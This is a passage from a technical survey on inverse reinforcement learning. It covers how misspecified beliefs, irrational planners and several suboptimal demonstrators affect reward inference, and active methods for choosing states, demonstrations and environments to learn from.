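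Mistaken beliefs have the same effect as wrong dynamics, because Alice plans with the dynamics she believes are true. In a version of an example by Skalse and Abate, she thinks the floor is slippery, so a step to the right is equally likely to go straight, diagonally up or diagonally down. One possible reward gives 1 for any step that ends further right. Another gives −1 for a straight step right and 2 for a diagonal one. Steps to the left earn the same amounts with the signs reversed. Both rewards average 1 for stepping right on a slippery floor, so Alice would behave identically under either. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, a robot would go right to maximise the first reward and left to maximise the second. Whatever the learner infers from Alice's behaviour will be badly wrong for at least one of the two rewards.

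Small errors in the observed policy can be just as harmful. If Alice values one of two actions 0.01 more than the other, she picks it 50.25% of the time, and if she values it 0.01 less, she picks it 49.75% of the time. The learner needs about 40,000 choices before the difference between these rates is twice the standard error, even though the preferences are opposite. Skalse and Abate prove that every continuous behavioural model has this weakness. Requiring all rewards to have the same size doesn't help, because shaping alone can make a reward large.

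These are worst-case results, so one bad pair of rewards is enough to break a guarantee. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards might remove the bad pairs, provided the true reward is still allowed. The short-sighted learners of Xu and colleagues did well with a deliberately wrong discount, but they were meant to copy the expert's behaviour, and a reward can reproduce that behaviour while misrepresenting her preferences.

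### Telling preferences from irrationality

A learner might try to infer Alice's competence as well as her preferences. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that behaviour alone can't determine both. They use "planner" to mean whatever turns a person's reward into a policy. Suppose Alice always walks around the vase.

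| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Intact vases are good | Chooses the best action |
| Broken vases are good | Chooses the worst action |
| Nothing matters | Follows Alice's actual policy, whatever the reward |
| 1 for each action Alice takes, 0 for the rest | Chooses the highest immediate reward |

All four pairs predict exactly what she does. Watching her in other houses can resolve much of the ambiguity due to shaping, but it can't separate the first two rows, because someone who always makes the worst choice for the opposite reward behaves the same everywhere as someone who always makes the best choice for the original one. Every possible reward fits her behaviour under some planner. Without any assumption about the planner, every policy the robot could follow falls short under some reward by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

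Preferring the simplest explanation gives little reason to choose the first row over the others. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. Running any pair that fits gives Alice's policy, and a few more lines of code turn that policy into the third or fourth row, so the programs for those rows are never much longer than the shortest program for a pair that fits. The second row needs little more than two minus signs added to the first.

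A realistic account of a person is probably longer, because it must describe her biases in detail. For example, people will pay more or less for goods after seeing an irrelevant number, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A preference for simplicity would then favour explanations that are useless to a robot.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that program length depends on the programming language, and that someone could contrive a language in which the sensible answer is a single character. They only conjecture that the sensible answer is long, and they support this informally, for example by noting that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently.

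A more obvious objection is that people often agree about what someone wants and when she is acting irrationally. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation, and call these normative assumptions. They hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, would suffice. Earlier researchers had inferred preferences together with specific biases, such as impatience. Another proposal starts with a planner that is close to Boltzmann-rational and adjusts it to fit the behaviour.

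The methods in earlier sections all assume a planner, so the argument doesn't show that they fail, but it does mean that the assumption has to come from somewhere other than the behaviour. Even a weak assumption can be useful. For instance, if Alice usually gets most of what she could get, the second row is ruled out.

### Several people who fall short

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, make an assumption of this kind. They suppose that the learner knows an upper limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far each person $k$ falls short of the best possible return. A reward $r$ is feasible only if

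$$J^*(r) - J^{k}(r) \le \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every person } k.$$

Here $J$ is the discounted average reward per step. An expert has $\epsilon_k = 0$. Because the shortfall scales with the reward, Kim and colleagues require rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1 over all states and actions.

Suboptimal demonstrators can provide evidence about states that an expert never visits. Suppose a person picks the kitchen, the study or the cellar each evening, and the kitchen is best. Alice always picks the kitchen. Ben splits his evenings equally between the kitchen and the study, and Carol does the same with the kitchen and the cellar. Ben and Carol each fall short of optimal by at most 0.1.

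| People observed | Share of all possible rewards that remain | Share of those in which the kitchen is best |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 33% | 100% |
| Ben and Carol | 5% | 50% |
| All three | 3% | 100% |

Alice's choices are consistent with the cellar being worthless or as good as the kitchen. Carol's show that it can't be much worse, because she goes there half the time and loses little. Far fewer rewards are consistent with Ben's and Carol's choices together than with Alice's. But in half of those rewards another room is best, by up to 0.2, so a smaller feasible set isn't always more useful. Kim and colleagues, who study what happens without an expert, credit Poiani and colleagues with showing in 2024 that suboptimal demonstrators narrow the set when an expert is also present.

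Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of possible rewards. It shrinks the set exactly when the new demonstrator's shortfall under some remaining reward exceeds their limit. For example, one reward might assign equal value to every state-action pair seen so far and zero to all others. If the earlier demonstrators covered ten pairs, each worth 1/10, and the new demonstrator is in other pairs 20% of the time, the shortfall is 0.2/10 = 0.02. This reward is therefore excluded if the new demonstrator's limit is below 0.02.

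Kim and colleagues also bound how far the truly optimal policy can fall short under any reward that remains. The bound is small if some mixture of the observed people behaves almost optimally and their limits are low. They prove another bound that requires no one to be nearly optimal. For every reward under which the optimal policy would fall short by more than $\delta$, there must be a person who satisfies two conditions:

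- Under some correct reward, the person's shortfall is within $\delta$ of the limit.
- The optimal policy beats that person by more under the wrong reward than under the correct one.

Each wrong reward then violates at least one demonstrator's limit and is ruled out, so the optimal policy falls short by at most $\delta$ under the remaining rewards. A loose limit helps little, but one that is too tight is worse because it can exclude the true reward, which no later data can restore.

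### Penalising what nobody tried

A reward that is the same everywhere satisfies all the constraints, so the learner needs some way to avoid it. One option is a penalty on combinations of state and action that nobody tried. For each of these, the learner requires

$$v(s) - r(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[v(s')] \ge \eta,$$

where $v(s)$ is the learner's estimate of the best value available from $s$. An untried action must therefore look worse than that value by at least $\eta$. A policy that spends a fraction $m$ of its time on untried combinations then falls short by at least $\eta m$ minus the smallest $\epsilon_k$. With $\eta = 0.1$, half the time on untried combinations and a smallest limit of 0.01, the shortfall is at least 0.04.

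This penalty is a guess about what the demonstrations don't show. If the best route runs through a door that no demonstrator opened, the penalty counts against the true reward. Kim and colleagues report no experiment that isolates the penalty's effect.

They also choose among the remaining rewards by maximising the gap in return between the average person and a baseline policy assumed to be much worse, such as acting at random. This excludes any reward under which the two have the same return.

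### Twenty portals and five tools

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20×20 grid with 20 portals that work only if the agent chooses to enter them. In one series, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, and no two knew the same one. The learner received 100 trajectories of 40 steps from each demonstrator. The table gives the shortfall of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps.

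| Demonstrators | Method | With one | With twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly knowledgeable | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The maximum entropy method adds up the likelihood of everyone's choices, so many poor demonstrators can outweigh one good one. In the feasible-set method, loose limits can keep the poor demonstrators from affecting the result. But Kim and colleagues set the maximum entropy method's temperature to 1 and spread a total reward of 1 over 2,000 combinations. Rewards that small may make everyone's choices look almost random, which could explain part of the difference between the two methods.

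Another test used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained to score solutions to arithmetic problems that require up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool and wrote a placeholder for the others. With one demonstrator, the model scored a correct solution above one with a single wrong tool 64% of the time. With all five, it did so 75% of the time. The maximum entropy method averaged 32%, below the 50% that guessing would give.

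The limits may be unknown in practice. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring performance on held-out data. The final limits are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and the demonstrations alone can't confirm them.

### Messy rooms, shared rooms and breathable air

States that people leave behind raise the same problems, usually with less information about who acted and under what conditions. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. Suppose a tidy room is worth 2 to him, so he tidies it on 88% of his free evenings. He is free one evening in five and the room is messy on all the others, so it is tidy 17.6% of the time. A learner that assumes he is always free will infer a value of about −1.5, as if he preferred the mess. The standard error is about 0.8 after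 ten evenings and 0.08 after a thousand, so observing more states narrows the estimate around the wrong value.

Knowing that Bob is sometimes busy isn't enough for the learner to infer whether he cares about tidiness. The room would be tidy just as often if he were indifferent to tidiness but free on 35% of evenings. The learner could distinguish the two explanations if it had states from evenings when it knew he was free.

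The state of a shared room reflects more than one person's wishes. Suppose Alice wants a lamp left on and Ben wants it off, each with a preference of strength 2, and each is the last to leave half the time. The lamp will be on in half of the sampled states. A learner that attributes every state to one person will infer that this person doesn't care about the lamp, although Alice and Ben both do. Alice may also keep her knives on a high shelf because Ben has a toddler. A robot that learned from their shared room might still put the knives up high after moving with her to a flat of her own, where there is no toddler.

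Breathable air differs from both cases because nobody arranged it. If the air stays breathable whatever Alice does, the likelihood ratio between wanting oxygen and being indifferent to it is 1 to 1, however many states are sampled. Shah and colleagues, who gave this example, think the problem matters little for household robots but may become important for more capable AI systems. A penalty for changing any feature would protect the air if oxygen were one of the features, though the penalty has other drawbacks.

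More states correct errors that vary independently from one state to the next. They reinforce errors that have the same cause every time.

| Source of the error | Effect of more states from the same source |
|---|---|
| A clumsy step or a lucky escape | The error averages out |
| A wrong temperature | The scale stays wrong, but the ranking is right |
| A wrong discount or mistaken beliefs | The learner may become surer of a wrong reward |
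| Bob's lack of time | The learner becomes surer that he likes mess |
| Two people with opposite wishes | The learner becomes surer of a compromise that neither holds |
| Air that nobody's choices produced | None |
| A planner that always chooses the worst action | None |

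## Choosing which states to ask about

In active inverse reinforcement learning, the learner chooses the states itself, whereas in most of the methods so far it was given them. It names a state, Alice shows what she would do there, and the learner updates its estimate of her reward before naming the next state. Its rule for choosing states is the sampling policy. In the worst case, no rule does much better than asking about every state equally often, but on easier problems a good rule can save a lot of Alice's time.

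### Where an answer would be informative

Suppose the learner has narrowed Alice's reward down to two possibilities and gives them equal probability. It can ask her which way she would turn at one of four junctions. The table shows how likely she is to turn left under each reward, and three measures, in bits, that the learner could use to choose a junction.

| Junction | Chance of left, first reward | Chance of left, second reward | Uncertainty about her turn | Spread of the two chances | Expected information gain |
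|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.06 |

Expected information gain is how much an answer should reduce the learner's uncertainty about the reward. To calculate it, the learner takes its uncertainty about Alice's action and subtracts the part that would remain if it knew her reward:

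$$\mathrm{EIG}(s) = H\big(\mathbb{E}_r[\pi_r(\cdot \mid s)]\big) - \mathbb{E}_r\big[H(\pi_r(\cdot \mid s))\big].$$

Here $H$ is entropy, $\pi_r$ is the policy Alice would follow if her reward were $r$, and the averages are over the rewards the learner still considers possible. At B, left and right are equally likely given what the learner knows, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. Even if it knew her reward, 0.47 bits would remain because she sometimes makes mistakes, so the gain from asking is 0.53 bits. If she turns left, the probability of the first reward rises from 50% to 90%, and a second question at B would gain only 0.21 bits.

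Alice's turn is just as hard to predict at C, but the learner would gain nothing by asking. Each turn is equally likely under both rewards, so neither answer would favour one reward over the other.

A learner that always asks where the demonstrator's action is most uncertain can waste every question. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) tested such a rule, which Kweon and colleagues had proposed in 2023, in a gridworld with a "jail" that nobody can leave. All five actions have the same effect there, so a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator picks among them at random, and the uncertainty is as high as it can be. The learner asked about the jail every time and learned nothing.

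*Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lopes, Melo and Montesano, 2009), which introduced active learning to the field, already avoided this trap. Its learner draws a sample of plausible rewards and computes the probability of each action under each one. For each action, it sorts these probabilities into intervals and computes the entropy of their distribution. It then asks about the state with the highest average entropy across actions. The "spread" column shows this average for the four junctions. It is zero at C, where both rewards give the same action probabilities, and the learner would ask at B or D.

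The tie between B and D is a weakness. Both rewards favour turning left at D, so the robot can already act well there without asking, and the answer would barely help to tell the rewards apart. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection with a different example.

The rule of Lopes and colleagues saves more questions when an answer about one state gives more information about others. In a 15×15 gridworld where only the goal's location was unknown, their learner needed about a third as many answers as one that asked at random. In a 10×10 gridworld where every square had its own unrelated reward, it had no apparent advantage. When an answer about one square gives little information about what Alice would do elsewhere, the learner has to ask about almost every square anyway.

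### Where a mistake would be costly

A robot may care less about how uncertain it is than about how much harm its uncertainty could do. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, have the learner plan with its single most probable reward, then test that plan against many other plausible rewards. For each state $s$ and sampled reward $r$, it calculates the loss

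$$V^*_r(s) - V^{\hat\pi}_r(s),$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the robot's current policy. The learner asks about the state with the highest 95th percentile of loss. Brown and colleagues call this method ActiveVaR, after "value at risk", the financial term for such a percentile.

Suppose the robot plans to turn left at the top of a staircase. This is correct under 90% of the plausible rewards but leads to a loss of 50 under the rest. In a doorway, the robot has a 50% chance of choosing correctly, and a mistake leads to a loss of 3. The 95th percentile of the loss is 50 at the staircase and 3 in the doorway, so the robot asks about the staircase, although it is less sure what Alice would do in the doorway. The rule misses rarer dangers. If the left turn were a mistake under only 4% of the rewards, the 95th percentile would be 0, no matter how large the loss from a fall.

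The learner can also use the percentile to decide when to stop asking. Once the highest value is below a chosen limit, such as 5% of the best possible return, the robot can start work. This assurance is only as reliable as the learner's prior and its model of how Alice makes choices.

In a gridworld with a barrier, where the robot could start in any state, asking about random states took on average 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst loss below 0.01. In other gridworlds, ActiveVaR's advantage was small when most states were informative and much larger when only a few starting states were. Brown and colleagues also used the method to teach a robot to place a vase on a table. A single demonstration could be consistent with placing the vase in the centre, above a cup, or anywhere at all. The learner generated 50 possible rearrangements of the other objects and asked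 for a demonstration in the one where its placement could be furthest from the right spot. In simulation, this reduced the placement error faster than asking about random arrangements.

In another version, the robot acts out its current plan from the riskiest state, and a person marks the good and bad parts. An earlier method that maximised information gain learned more from each of these critiques, but took 866 seconds to choose what to show, compared with 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR.

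Measuring loss from a state onwards can also lead a method to ask about the wrong state. In an example adapted from Bajgar and colleagues, a robot comes to two forks in a row. The rewards are +2 and −2 for the two branches of the first fork, and +10 and −10 for those of the second. The robot doesn't know which branch has which reward at either fork. With a discount of 0.9, its largest possible loss is 22 from the first fork and 20 from the second, so ActiveVaR asks about the first. If the robot is equally likely to start at either fork, a reliable answer about the first would reduce its expected loss from 10.5 to 9.5, while one about the second would reduce it to 1.

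### Asking until the policy is reliable

PAC-EIG, the method that Bajgar and colleagues propose, addresses this by treating each decision separately. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". The learner's target is a policy that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, falls short of the best possible return by no more than $\epsilon$. For each state, it considers the immediate regret

$$R(s) = V^*(s) - Q^*(s, \hat\pi(s)),$$

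which is the cost of taking the robot's action once and acting optimally afterwards. If this is below $(1-\gamma)\epsilon$ in every state, the total shortfall is below $\epsilon$. With a discount of 0.9, for example, a robot that loses less than 0.1 at each step loses less than 1 in total.

The learner then compares the robot's action in each state with every alternative. It labels the action "correct" if it is at least as good as the alternative, "approximately correct" if it is worse by less than $(1-\gamma)\epsilon$, and "not correct" otherwise. PAC-EIG chooses the question with the highest expected information gain about these labels, rather than about the reward. It would never ask about junction D, where turning left is correct under both rewards.

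Maximising information about the size of the regret would be simpler, but it can fail badly. Suppose one action is worth 0 and two others are worth +50 and −100, but the robot doesn't know which of the two is which, so it chooses the action worth 0. It knows that its regret is exactly 50, so this approach gives it no reason to ask, even though one reliable answer would gain it 50. A robot using PAC-EIG would ask, because the labels for the two risky actions are uncertain.

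Bajgar and colleagues prove that PAC-EIG cannot stall in this way. They assume that the learner knows the dynamics and that Alice is Boltzmann-rational, with ordinary optimal values and a known reliability $\beta$. As long as no policy meets the target, some state must have a probability of at least $\delta/S$ that the robot's action there is "not correct". The robot always picks the action most likely to be optimal, so there is also a probability of at least $1/A$ that it is right. Alice would behave differently in the two cases, so her answer is informative. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the expected gain from the best question is at least

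$$\frac{\delta\,\big(1 - e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\big)^2}{4A^2(A-1)^3 S}.$$

The learner's initial uncertainty about the labels is finite, so dividing it by this minimum gain gives an upper bound on the expected number of questions. The bound is infinite when $\beta = 0$, because someone who acts at random reveals nothing about her reward.

The limit is far too loose for planning. For 64 states, five actions, $\beta = 2$, an allowed immediate regret of 0.01 and $\delta = 0.1$, it is about 15 trillion questions, whereas Bajgar and colleagues ran their experiments for 150. They call the result the first theoretical guarantee for active inverse reinforcement learning with noisy demonstrations, although *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Melo and Lopes, 2013) had already bounded the number of samples for an active method.

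The experiments favour PAC-EIG less clearly than the theory does. In 8×8 gridworlds where the robot could start anywhere, ActiveVaR roughly matched it, while the other earlier rules did worse. In 10×10 gridworlds with only two possible starting squares, PAC-EIG performed about as well as ActiveVaR and a rule that maximised information about the reward. A version of PAC-EIG that multiplied each state's regret by how often the robot visits it did much better, reaching zero regret within 50 questions. In those gridworlds, ignoring squares the robot would rarely enter mattered more than choosing the right measure of uncertainty.

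### A single choice or a whole trajectory

Asking Alice about isolated states can be awkward. A driver, for example, would probably rather drive for a few minutes in a simulator than say what she would do in a hundred unrelated snapshots. But if the learner asks for a whole trajectory, it chooses only the first state. Alice's policy then becomes the sampling policy and, together with the dynamics, determines the remaining states.

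The expected information gain of a trajectory has the same form as before, with the probability of her whole sequence of actions in place of a single action. The learner can estimate it by simulation. It samples plausible rewards, simulates Alice's behaviour under each from the proposed starting state, and averages

$$\ln p(\tau \mid r) - \ln p(\tau),$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the average probability of trajectory $\tau$ across the sampled rewards. The transition probabilities cancel out, as they do in importance weights.

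Suppose Alice's route takes her through junctions A, C and B. The learner sees three choices but gains only 0.53 bits, all from B. Three separate answers at B would give 0.86 bits. In their first paper, Bajgar and colleagues found the same pattern in gridworlds where trajectories averaged 8.8 steps. The learner gained more from one trajectory than from one isolated answer, but more still from 8.8 well-chosen answers. Which method is better depends on whether the demonstrator finds it easier to continue for nine steps or to answer nine separate questions.

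In a gridworld with only three unknown rewards, for mud, water and lava, a trajectory was barely more useful than a single answer. Nearly all the information came from a few squares next to these obstacles, so once the learner started Alice in the right place, her first step revealed most of what it needed.

### Walking to the question

These methods let the learner start Alice wherever it likes. A robot in an unfamiliar building can only ask about the place where it is standing, and it may not know how to get anywhere else. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022) study this problem in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner begins every episode in the same state, knows neither the dynamics nor the demonstrator's policy, and sees what the demonstrator would do in each state it reaches.

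The demonstrator's advice alone would not be enough to infer what she wants. In their example, four paths lead to different objects, and she recommends the path to a carrot. She might still prefer the treasure at the end of another path if that path is very hard to travel. The robot has to try the paths itself to find out whether she recommended the carrot because she prefers it or because it is easier to reach.

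The AceIRL algorithm keeps an upper bound on the reward error for each combination of state, action and time step. The bound shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of visits. A simple version of the algorithm treats these bounds as rewards and plans a policy that maximizes their total. The full version predicts how much uncertainty would remain after each exploration policy, and ignores uncertainty that matters only to policies it has already ruled out as clearly worse than optimal.

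In the worst case, AceIRL's guarantee requires the same order of samples as uniform sampling with query access. In practice, having to reach states by moving through the environment can take many more samples. The table shows how many samples each method needed to bring the robot's regret below 40% of the worst possible, averaged over 50 runs.

| Environment | Query access, uniform sampling | Random exploration | AceIRL |
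|---|---|---|---|
| Four paths | 1,900 | 17,840 | 10,780 |
| Double chain | 1,980 | 23,640 | 11,580 |
| Chain | 78 | 161 | 142 |
| Gridworld | 43 | 45 | 48 |

The first two environments consist of long chains of states, and a robot can reach the end of a chain only by passing through every earlier state. Careful exploration used 40% to 51% fewer samples there but still needed almost six times as many as query access. The simple version needed 24,180 samples on the four paths, more than random exploration. In the gridworld, all three methods did about equally well.

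### A teacher who knows the reward

Someone who already knows the reward can choose more informative demonstrations than a learner, who has to guess which questions to ask. In the house with the cellar, Alice's walk from the hall to the kitchen shows only that the cellar's reward is at most 1.9 per step. If she starts in the cellar, her first step lowers that limit to 0.9, which makes the limit from the hall redundant. This one demonstration, from a room she would normally never enter, shows everything her policy can reveal about the cellar's reward.

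In *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, Cakmak and Lopes (2012) introduced an algorithm that selects demonstrations by repeatedly adding the one that removes the largest volume of possible rewards. They also turned the algorithm into instructions for human teachers, and a user study showed them to be useful.

Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the volume of the set of remaining rewards can be misleading. If two actions are equally good in some state and the teacher demonstrates both, the learner can infer that their values are equal. The remaining rewards then lie on a surface, which has zero volume, so the algorithm stops, even though the surface may still contain many rewards that lead to different actions in other states.

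Brown and Niekum's alternative, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), uses the inequalities that define the feasible reward set. When the reward is a weighted sum of features with weights $w$, each demonstrated action $a$ in state $s$ shows that

$$w \cdot \big(\mu(s,a) - \mu(s,b)\big) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every other action } b,$$

where $\mu(s,a)$ is the feature counts that follow from taking $a$ in $s$ and behaving optimally afterwards. SCOT lists the inequalities for every state and discards the redundant ones, such as the limit of 1.9 on the cellar. It then repeatedly picks the demonstration that establishes the most inequalities not yet covered, until none is left. This is the standard greedy method for the set cover problem, in which the aim is to cover a list of items with as few sets as possible.

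They compared the two algorithms on 20 random 9×9 gridworlds with eight features, using demonstrations of a single state and action.

| Teaching algorithm | Demonstrations chosen | Loss of the learner's policy | Wrong actions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 random points | 5.2 | 1.54 | 31% | 568 seconds |
| Volume, 10 million random points | 8.5 | 0.56 | 19% | 10,291 seconds |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 1 second |

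The volume method used fewer demonstrations only because it stopped too early. About 17 demonstrations were enough to convey nearly everything the learner needed.

SCOT has to know the optimal policy, so a learner can't use it to choose questions, but it gives an approximate benchmark for how well a learner could do with ideal questions. On 100 random 10×10 gridworlds, Brown and Niekum found that ActiveVaR came close to this benchmark. Lopes and colleagues' rule did well at first but ended up no better than asking at random.

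A learner that knows it is being taught can also draw conclusions from what the teacher leaves out. Brown and Niekum describe a row of coloured squares where a demonstration fits several preferences equally well. If the teacher had always preferred black squares, she could have shown this much more clearly by starting at the far left and walking all the way to the right. Their learner therefore gives less weight to rewards for which the teacher could have given a more informative demonstration. In a simulated ball-sorting task, it learned faster than an ordinary Bayesian learner when SCOT chose the demonstrations. It could draw the wrong conclusions from someone who wasn't trying to teach, because she would have no reason to choose the most informative starting point.

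### Choosing the environment

Even an ideal teacher can't convey more about her reward than her policy in one environment reveals. Watching her under different dynamics can remove much of the remaining ambiguity, so the learner may do better by choosing the environment. This makes sense when changing the environment takes less effort than collecting a demonstration. For example, a robotics laboratory can easily change an object's weight or a surface's friction, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time.

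Villin and colleagues give the learner a fixed list of possible dynamics. In each round, it picks one and receives $m$ trajectories from the demonstrator. They measure the information that dynamics $P$ provide by a matrix $\mathcal{H}_P$, the curvature described earlier, and add these matrices up over the first $k$ rounds to get $\mathcal{H}_k$. The value of choosing $P$ next is

$$g_k(P) = \big\lVert\, \mathcal{H}_k^{-1/2}\, \mathcal{H}_P\, \mathcal{H}_k^{-1/2} \,\big\rVert,$$

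which is large when $P$ is informative about parts of the reward that earlier rounds have left uncertain. (If no dynamics on the list reveal some part of the reward, the formula leaves that part out.)

For example, suppose the learner has 100 units of information about how much Alice dislikes stairs and 1 unit about how much she dislikes noise. One house would add 10 units about stairs, and another would add half a unit about noise. The values of $g_k$ are 10/100 = 0.1 and 0.5/1 = 0.5, so the learner chooses the second house. When the learned reward is transferred to $P$, the robot's shortfall is at most $g_k(P)$ times a factor that doesn't depend on $P$, so the learner always asks for demonstrations in the environment where its guarantee is weakest.

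$\mathcal{H}_P$ depends on the true reward, which the learner is still estimating. Villin and colleagues therefore begin with a warm-up phase in which the learner cycles through all the dynamics. Once its reward estimate is accurate enough to give roughly the right curvatures, it starts choosing the dynamics with the highest $g_k(P)$.

After $n$ rounds, the worst shortfall across the list is of order

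$$\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{n\,m},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $d_U$ is the number of independent reward parameters that the listed dynamics can reveal together, and $d_\star$ is a related measure that also reflects how noisy the demonstrations are. Doubling the number of rounds roughly halves the error. The number of dynamics on the list affects only the length of the warm-up. If only one of 100 houses is informative, cycling through them forever wastes most of the demonstrations, and the corresponding guarantee has 100 in place of $d_U$.

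The guarantee requires that the warm-up take up at most half of the rounds and that $m$ not be too large. It also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the learner knows all the listed dynamics, and that the demonstrator is optimal for the return plus an entropy bonus of known weight. If the assumed entropy weight is wrong, the bound gains a term proportional to how suboptimal the demonstrator is under the assumed model. For dynamics that aren't on the list, any part of the reward that no listed dynamics reveal adds a further error, which more demonstrations can't reduce.

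Villin and colleagues tested the method on small random environments, with ten sets of dynamics to choose from and one trajectory per round. The choice mattered a lot when the ten sets differed in irregular ways, but made no difference when they all revealed the same information. The table shows the worst shortfall, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 unseen sets of dynamics after 100 trajectories. "Environment design", an earlier method by Buening and colleagues, looks for dynamics where the current reward estimate is likely to perform worst.

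| How the learner chose the dynamics | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|
| Highest $g_k(P)$ from the start | 12.6 |
| Warm-up, then highest $g_k(P)$ | 13.6 |
| Environment design | 16.5 |
| Each in turn | 19.6 |
| The same one every time | 24.4 |

The largest saving was in a set of 100 random mazes, where a learner that skipped the warm-up did as well after 20 trajectories as one that cycled through the mazes did after 100. The two-phase method, which spent a third of its budget on the warm-up, took about 60 trajectories to catch up with the learner that skipped it. The warm-up in the theory is probably longer than necessary, but the theorem doesn't cover a learner without one, and nobody has yet proved that skipping it is safe.

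The learner often chose unsolvable mazes. If walls block every goal but leave the rest of the maze open, the demonstrator wanders at random. Her wandering shows that all the squares she can reach are worth the same to her. A successful run to a goal would show this less directly.
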